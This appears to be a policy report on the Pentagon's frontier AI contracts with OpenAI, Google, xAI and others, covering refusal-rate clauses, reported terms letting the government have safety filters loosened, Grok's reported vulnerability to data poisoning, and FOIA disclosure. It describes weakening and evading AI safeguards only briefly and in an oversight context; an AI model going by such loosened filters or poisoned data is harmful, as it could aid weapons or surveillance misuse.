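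A refusal rate can't distinguish between these readings. If a model declines 80 out of 1,000 requests and retraining cuts this to 10, the 70 new answers might all be about enemy missiles, or one might be a list of people to kill. The parts of the document that the government left unredacted set no number and don't specify the kinds of request.

Removing the phrase "minimal refusal rates" also doesn't show how the finished model behaves. The February 27 amendment still has the heading about testing and refining Mission Models. OpenAI could have rejected the phrase as a contractual duty and still trained a model to refuse less, as Anthropic did while keeping some of its safeguards. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing refusal rates for its military and commercial models on the same set of requests.

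### Google's terms

Google signed its agreement for classified networks in the last week of April. GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes* reports that Google confirmed signing, and that people with knowledge of the deal said it allows "any lawful governmental purpose". Most other public details come from The Information, the technology news site that first reported the deal.

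Google appears to have given up more control than OpenAI did. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Under such terms, if Gemini blocked an analyst's question about a nerve agent, the Pentagon could have Google loosen the filter. OpenAI says it could refuse such a request.

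The reported limits are also weak. According to an anonymous source cited in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the two sides agreed that Google's models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and ...". In a contract, "should not" usually expresses a wish rather than the duty that "shall not" would create. The oversight condition may also apply to both uses, which would allow the Pentagon to conduct mass surveillance as long as somebody supervised it. Because the contract is classified, outsiders can't check whether the source reproduced its wording exactly.

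Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticized the deal on these grounds, writing that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A Google spokesperson responded to critics by saying the company was committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against both uses without appropriate human oversight. That describes Google's beliefs and doesn't contradict Turner's point about what Google can enforce.

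Other employees protested, but with less effect than the 2018 protests over Project Maven. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military and would continue, according to Fortune (2026). Since Maven, Google's main rivals had accepted similar terms, so its withdrawal would have deprived the Pentagon of little. The government's treatment of Anthropic had also shown how much a refusal could hurt a company.

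Google's and xAI's released papers have no "System Oversight" section. This seems to fit the reports that Google has less control, but it is weak evidence, because OpenAI's section appeared only in its classified-network amendment, and the government had not yet released the equivalent papers for Google and xAI.

### xAI's terms

xAI reached a deal to put Grok on classified systems by 23 February, four days before OpenAI signed, and TechRadar had already listed it among the companies that accepted "all lawful uses". It does not seem to have published any contract wording or any limits of its own for military use. Warren asked Hegseth how the February terms differed from those that the Pentagon announced in May, so even a senator who had followed the company's awards for a year apparently did not know.

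After SpaceX absorbed xAI, Vincent reported the arrival of "Starshield AI's Grok" on GenAI.mil. Starshield is the name of SpaceX's government business. It is not public whether xAI's 2025 agreement, signed through AIQ Phase, still covers any of this work.

### The eight agreements of May 2026

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover both secret networks and the most highly classified ones.

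The announcement made the deals sound more complete than they were. A Pentagon spokesperson acknowledged that some companies were already on contract while others were, in the words of Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), "still finalizing the details". The Pentagon did not say when the tools would be available or what, if anything, it was paying. Oracle joined the list a few hours after the other seven companies.

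Michael explained the number of suppliers by telling CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner." Referring to Anthropic without naming it, he said this partner had not wanted to work on the Pentagon's terms. Avoiding such reliance is a sensible lesson from a dispute in which the military stood to lose a tool it was using. Warren also suspects another motive, citing a New York Times report that officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

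The eight companies provide different services, so the same wording may affect them differently. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run data centers in which the Pentagon can use other companies' models. Michael also mentioned open-source suppliers, presumably Nvidia and Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs. A developer that hands over a model the Pentagon can run and modify itself has no safety stack to control, so its only safeguard is a written limit. Warren asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, since the company had not yet publicly released a model.

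The phrase "lawful operational use" leaves the limits to Congress, and Axios reported in April that lawmakers were far from setting any. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had proposed a "five-second rule" that would give a person at least a few seconds to consider an AI weapon's decision before approving it. Such a law would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used, and would supply a specific rule for the clauses in OpenAI's contract that depend on existing law.

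Warren also asked whether all eight companies had accepted identical terms, and whether OpenAI's 1 May wording matched the wording it had published in February. OpenAI had urged the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms as OpenAI. If the Pentagon did, Google's reported promise to change its safety settings on request is hard to explain, because OpenAI says it made no such promise. Warren wanted answers by 20 July, but the Pentagon does not seem to have answered publicly.

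## What has been disclosed, and what is withheld?

The Pentagon and the four companies voluntarily disclosed the size of the 2025 agreements and described their purpose in general terms. Most of the other public information came out through lawsuits. Anthropic's court cases revealed the negotiations over permitted uses, and a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lawsuit by The Intercept produced the only substantial contract text from the original agreements. The public still can't see a list of the prototypes or most of the terms on testing and oversight.

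| Channel | When | Voluntary or forced | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award notices | June and July 2025 | Routine practice | Ceilings, first payments, general purpose |
| Company posts | From June 2025 | Voluntary | Intended uses and, in 2026, some of OpenAI's contract wording |
| Procurement records | August 2025 to March 2026 | Routine practice | Dates, totals, the "competed" entry |
| Letters from Congress | September 2025 to July 2026 | Requests with no legal force | No public reply |
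| Anthropic's court cases | From March 2026 | Forced on the government | Emails, the risk memo, Claude's usage limits and testing |
| Anonymous sources | Mostly 2026 | Leaks | Google's terms, use of Claude in Iran |
| FOIA lawsuit | Published September 2026 | Forced | More than 400 pages of contract papers |

### What the Pentagon and the companies chose to publish

The Pentagon posts a daily list of awards worth $7.5 million or more. The four agreements qualified because of their ceilings, since the amounts first obligated were much smaller. These notices were the public's best early source of information on the agreements' funding.

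In July 2025 DefenseScoop asked CDAO whether it had made any awards yet under the four deals, and an official declined to answer directly. DefenseScoop described the deals as indefinite-delivery contracts, under which an agency orders work in batches, but the notices describe them as other transaction agreements, each with an initial payment.

Other accounts also disagree on basic facts. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* describes Anthropic's $200 million contract as covering the use of Claude in classified systems. But Claude reached those systems through Palantir, and the 2025 prototypes probably ran on unclassified networks. A reporter could have checked this in the full agreement, given access to it.

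OpenAI has published more contract wording than the other three companies. Besides its clauses on surveillance and weapons, OpenAI quoted one that bars the use of its system for domestic law enforcement except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law. The act restricts the use of troops to enforce civilian law. OpenAI chose which clauses to quote, so outsiders can't check whether other parts of the contract weaken them.

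In March 2026 The Intercept asked for the specific language behind OpenAI's claims. OpenAI and its staff did not respond to that request, the Defense Department did not comment, and neither side released the contract.

### Gaps in the procurement databases

Until early 2026, anyone could look up other transaction agreements in the Federal Procurement Data System, a government database, without identifying themselves. In late February, its main website began sending visitors to SAM.gov, where they need an account to see the records. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the government also sharply limited automated downloads from the new site. Needing an account is a small obstacle for someone who wants one record. The download limits matter more to researchers who compare thousands of records and to commercial sites that republish the data.

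Poulson's main example is a $3.5 million contract under which OpenAI trained staff at U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare headquarters, to use AI. That is about 75% more than the Pentagon is known to have committed under OpenAI's $200 million agreement, yet the contract received almost no attention. It was active on 2 March 2026, when OpenAI announced that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services. The contract is consistent with that announcement because Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency. But Cyber Command works closely with the NSA, so readers of the announcement might have wanted to know about the contract.

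The databases also contain false entries. Ronald Lovelace, a security researcher, inserted two fictitious $1 subcontracts to OpenAI to demonstrate a weakness, and says he reported the problem to GSA's inspector general. There is no sign that anyone tampered with the records of the four 2025 agreements, whose opening figures match the Pentagon's notices.

The Pentagon can also remove records. Poulson reports in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that about $200 million in AI surveillance contracts disappeared from public view, including a $142 million contract for Project Maven. A defense official justified the deletion by citing national security exceptions in the ordinary procurement rules. The four frontier AI records are still visible on HigherGov, but a later record of classified work might never appear.

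### Senator Warren's letters

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, has pressed hardest for the terms. She first wrote on 10 September 2025, about xAI alone. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, she asked the department to explain by 24 September:

1. whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government;
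2. whether the contract had gone through a review by the Department of Government Efficiency, which Musk had led;
3. what work xAI was to do;
4. how the Pentagon planned to use Grok;
5. who would be accountable if Grok caused an operational or security failure.

No reply seems to be public. The contract papers released a year later partly answer the third question, and Grok's addition to GenAI.mil partly answers the fourth. The questions about Musk and accountability remain unanswered.

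Warren (2026) wrote her second letter after the deal to put Grok on classified systems. She cited Wall Street Journal reports that a classified NSA review had found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models. People who had reviewed Grok for the government told the newspaper that it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model by planting false or biased material in its data. The Pentagon's chief of responsible AI had reportedly circulated memos about Grok's safety and then resigned, partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought.

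In the letter, dated 15 March 2026, Warren gave Hegseth until 30 March to answer ten questions and requests. She asked for a copy of the classified-systems agreement and all the department's communications about it with xAI, Musk and anyone acting for him. She also asked for the department's correspondence about Grok with the NSA and GSA, and a summary of both agencies' concerns.

The remaining questions were about safeguards. Warren asked what would stop Grok from leaking secrets or contributing to a mistaken strike, whether the Pentagon had required fixes for the problems its own staff had found, and whether it had put Grok through the usual test and evaluation process. She asked for unclassified answers where possible, which she could have published.

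Again, no reply seems to be public. The best evidence that Warren did not get the contract terms is her later letter to Hegseth, dated 2 July. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, she complained that despite earlier congressional requests, the department had given "no details of the breadth or substance of the contracts" except that they permit lawful operational use on classified systems. She also accused the department of releasing "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The Pentagon may have answered some of her other questions privately, or briefed members of Congress in a classified setting.

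*Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) also urges Google, SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to publish their contracts in full. None of the seven seems to have complied. The list does not include OpenAI, the eighth company on the classified networks.

### Other pressure from Congress

A single senator can request a document but cannot compel the Pentagon to produce it. Committees can issue subpoenas, normally with the support of the chair or a majority. In February 2026 the advocacy group Common Cause (2026) asked congressional committees to call Hegseth to testify about the "all lawful purposes" demand and to request documents on surveillance and autonomous weapons from the Pentagon and all four companies. If the committees have obtained such documents, they have not published them.

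Other letters were more about how Anthropic was treated than about the terms of its agreement. On 27 February the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published a letter warning Hegseth that a supply-chain-risk designation could damage Anthropic's reputation and its contracts with other firms.

No audit of the four agreements appears to be public. Congress's audit office can normally examine a company's records if its agreement provides for more than $5 million in payments. Each of the four agreements has a ceiling of $200 million, so they probably meet that test, unless the Pentagon waived the requirement or an exception applied. The Pentagon also sends Congress a yearly list of "other transaction" agreements, the legal category these four belong to, but that list is unpublished.

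### The Freedom of Information Act lawsuit

FOIA gives anyone the right to request records from a federal agency. The agency normally has 20 working days to decide what it will release, though it can take longer in unusual circumstances. If it misses the deadline or refuses, the requester can sue in federal court, where the agency has to justify whatever it withholds.

The Intercept worked with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit legal group, to obtain the Pentagon's frontier AI contracts. Its request covered only final, signed documents. By 8 September 2026, when The Intercept published its articles, the government had released more than 400 pages, which the legal group posted on its website. The articles do not give the dates of the request or the lawsuit, or name the court.

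The papers come from the original agreements with all four companies and later amendments. Only one document concerns a classified-network deployment, OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026. The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent papers from the other contractors, including Google and xAI, and for the version of OpenAI's earlier amendment that the government now calls correct, after the dispute over "minimal refusal rates".

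That dispute also casts some doubt on the rest of the release, because if the government did send a draft by mistake, other papers in the set could also be drafts. According to The Intercept, Pentagon records staff selected the disputed paper and the department cleared it for release. The Intercept's quotations from the original 2025 agreements are more reliable, because the same wording appears in papers from several companies and nobody has publicly disputed it.

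The government blacked out much of the text, including the descriptions of work added in later versions. The Intercept attributes the redactions to military secrecy and corporate confidentiality but does not list the legal exemptions page by page. Such heavy redaction is not unusual for military AI. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* describes an Air Force laboratory that paid a generative AI company more than $100,000 and then blacked out entire pages of the records.

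A second lawsuit seeks records of how senior officials use generative AI, not of what the contracts allow. The War Horse, a nonprofit news outlet that covers the military, requested the records on 31 July 2026. Its request covers Hegseth, his deputies and the head of CDAO, among others. The Pentagon did not produce the records in time, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026). The group sued on the outlet's behalf on 15 September. The records could show whether officials have typed secret material into commercial chatbots, but they would reveal little about the prototypes unless those officials used them.

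### Court filings and anonymous sources

Anthropic's lawsuits forced the government to explain itself in public. Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026), a 48-page filing of 9 March, cites the Pentagon's letter of 3 March as an exhibit and describes Claude as reportedly the department's most widely used frontier model. That description helped Anthropic's case, so it warrants some caution. Later evidence was more useful because each side could challenge the other's account of the negotiations, the risk memo and the testing of Claude.

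The lawsuits revealed little about the prototypes Anthropic built for CDAO. The courts had to decide whether Hegseth had the power to exclude Anthropic and had used it fairly, and neither side needed to discuss the prototypes to argue those questions.

The most specific public description of work under any of the four agreements is one sentence in a New York Times explainer, *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). It reports that the Pentagon was using Anthropic's technology to analyze imagery and other intelligence data as part of the $200 million pilot, separately from the Palantir arrangement. Military imagery is often classified, but there is evidence that the prototypes ran on unclassified networks. The pilot may have used unclassified images, such as commercial satellite photos, or its scope may have been broader than the released papers suggest.

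The same article cites two anonymous people familiar with the technology who said Claude was being used in the war with Iran. Anonymous sources have been right about important matters in this story, including Google's classified deal, which the company later confirmed. But they usually can't show readers a document, and readers can't tell what they left out.

### The legal grounds for secrecy

Three FOIA exemptions are most relevant to the contract papers.

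**Exemption 1** covers information that the government has properly classified to protect national defense or foreign policy. The Pentagon can't use it merely because a paragraph concerns the military. A document can mix classified and unclassified paragraphs, so the rest of OpenAI's February amendment may be classified even though some of it has been released.

**Exemption 4** covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use by no longer requiring proof that release would substantially harm the company's competitive position. Information now qualifies if the company normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

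This exemption would readily cover a company's price list or its method of fine-tuning a model. It applies less clearly to a term the Pentagon wrote, because the government did not obtain that term from the company. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the "minimal refusal rates" wording, so that phrase would have been hard to withhold as OpenAI's confidential information. The clauses OpenAI has posted on its website are no longer private.

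**Exemption 3** covers information that another law protects. The statute on other transactions contains such a protection, which lasts for five years after the Pentagon receives the material. It applies to three kinds of paper that a company submits while seeking an award:

- its proposal and supporting documents;
- a business plan submitted in confidence;
- technical information submitted in confidence.

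For example, if xAI sent CDAO a proposal in May 2025, nobody could use FOIA to force its release before May 2030. This makes it much harder to learn how CDAO chose the companies, because the proposals would show what each one offered. The protection is a weaker reason to withhold the signed agreements, which are not among the three kinds of paper it covers. The Pentagon could still argue that a passage in an agreement copies protected material from a proposal.

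Two other rules favor release. An agency can generally withhold information only if it foresees that release would actually harm an interest that an exemption protects. That requirement doesn't apply if another law prohibits disclosure or Exemption 3 applies. The agency must also release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. If The Intercept challenges the redaction of the entire "System Oversight" section, the Pentagon will have to persuade a judge that it could not reasonably have released any of it.

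### Which terms could the Pentagon publish?

The case for secrecy is strongest where a contract term would reveal what the military is trying to do. Suppose a company agrees to build an agent that finds a particular type of mobile missile launcher in satellite photographs. If that term were published, the launcher's owner would learn that American analysts want help finding it, and perhaps that they have trouble doing so now. The benchmark tasks that the Pentagon shares with companies could reveal even more, because they include the answers.

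Security is a good reason to withhold some oversight terms too. An employee who knows which words trigger a filter can avoid them. Publishing the names of engineers a company places at a combat headquarters could also put them at risk.

Google, OpenAI and xAI have legitimate secrets because they compete for the same military work, and a rival could use their detailed prices or training methods. The five-year protection from disclosure exists partly to reassure firms that don't usually do defense work. If they expected competitors to read their proposals, some would stay away or offer the Pentagon only their less valuable ideas.

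None of this is a strong reason to withhold the terms on permitted uses. OpenAI has already published some of its own, including clauses from an agreement for classified networks, with no known harm to a military operation. It also urged the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer, so it is unlikely to see them as a competitive advantage. Google might find it embarrassing to confirm that it agreed to adjust its safety settings on request, but that would not make the term a trade secret.

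The Pentagon already publishes Directive 3000.09, its main policy on human control of autonomous weapons, so disclosing a contract clause that repeats the policy would tell an enemy nothing new. Disclosing a stricter limit might help an enemy. For example, an enemy that knows a person must approve every strike could try to act faster than that person can decide. But the Pentagon could publish the general rule and withhold the operational detail.

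In George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who studied the $1 deals, describes "regulation by contract", in which agreements between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, in place of laws and regulations. This is the best reason to publish the terms, because citizens can't read an unpublished contract and ask their representatives to change it, as they can with a law.

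The Pentagon could also discuss testing more openly than it has in its answers. Jack Shanahan, who ran the department's first joint AI center, told DefenseScoop that he had talked about testing without disclosing sensitive projects. "I owe it to people to talk about this," he said. The Pentagon could publish whether a model must pass a test before operational use, who runs the test and whether the developer sees the results. It could keep the test questions and any unfixed weaknesses secret.

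The oversight section would be harder to divide into public and withheld parts, but probably not impossible. For example, a clause might require OpenAI to use a particular set of warning signs to identify suspected surveillance of Americans and report it to a named Pentagon office within 24 hours. The Pentagon could black out the warning signs and the office's contact details and publish the rest. The public would then know that OpenAI must report suspected surveillance, and how quickly, without learning how to avoid detection.

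The Pentagon could also publish total payments in most cases. It published the first obligations on the day of the awards, and a yearly total for each company would reveal much less than the price of a particular tool would. Yearly totals would show whether payments under any of the four agreements have come close to $200 million.

Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology told The Intercept that the public deserves to know "how and under what constraints" the department uses this technology. The department could publish the constraints much more easily than the uses. It could probably say who had to approve Claude's suggestions for targets in Iran without exposing intelligence sources, which a full account of how Claude helped choose those targets could reveal.

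### What is known and unknown

The table covers the 2025 agreements and the 2026 deals that followed them, as of early December 2026.

| Subject | Known | Partly known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $200 million ceilings; just under $2 million first committed to each company; one dollar added for OpenAI by March 2026 | Payments through other contracts, such as OpenAI's work for Cyber Command | Later totals for Anthropic, Google and xAI; the price of classified-network work |
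| Tasks | Prototypes, model refinement, information sharing, exercises | Anthropic's reported work on imagery and intelligence data | The full list of prototypes; most of the work added in 2026 |
| Permitted uses | The Pentagon's "lawful operational use" standard for classified networks; OpenAI's published clauses | Google's reported limits; the status of OpenAI's March wording | xAI's limits, if any; most use terms in the original agreements |
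| Oversight | A "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's February amendment | OpenAI's account of its filters and cleared staff | What that section requires; whether Google and xAI have an equivalent |
| Testing | Pentagon tests of new Claude models; a duty on OpenAI to test and refine its Mission Models | Reported NSA and GSA concerns about Grok | Test results; whether a prototype must pass before troops use it |
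| Actual use | Number of GenAI.mil users; routine office work on the portal | Reported use of Claude to identify targets in Iran | How models affected particular decisions; error rates; which 2025 prototypes reached troops |
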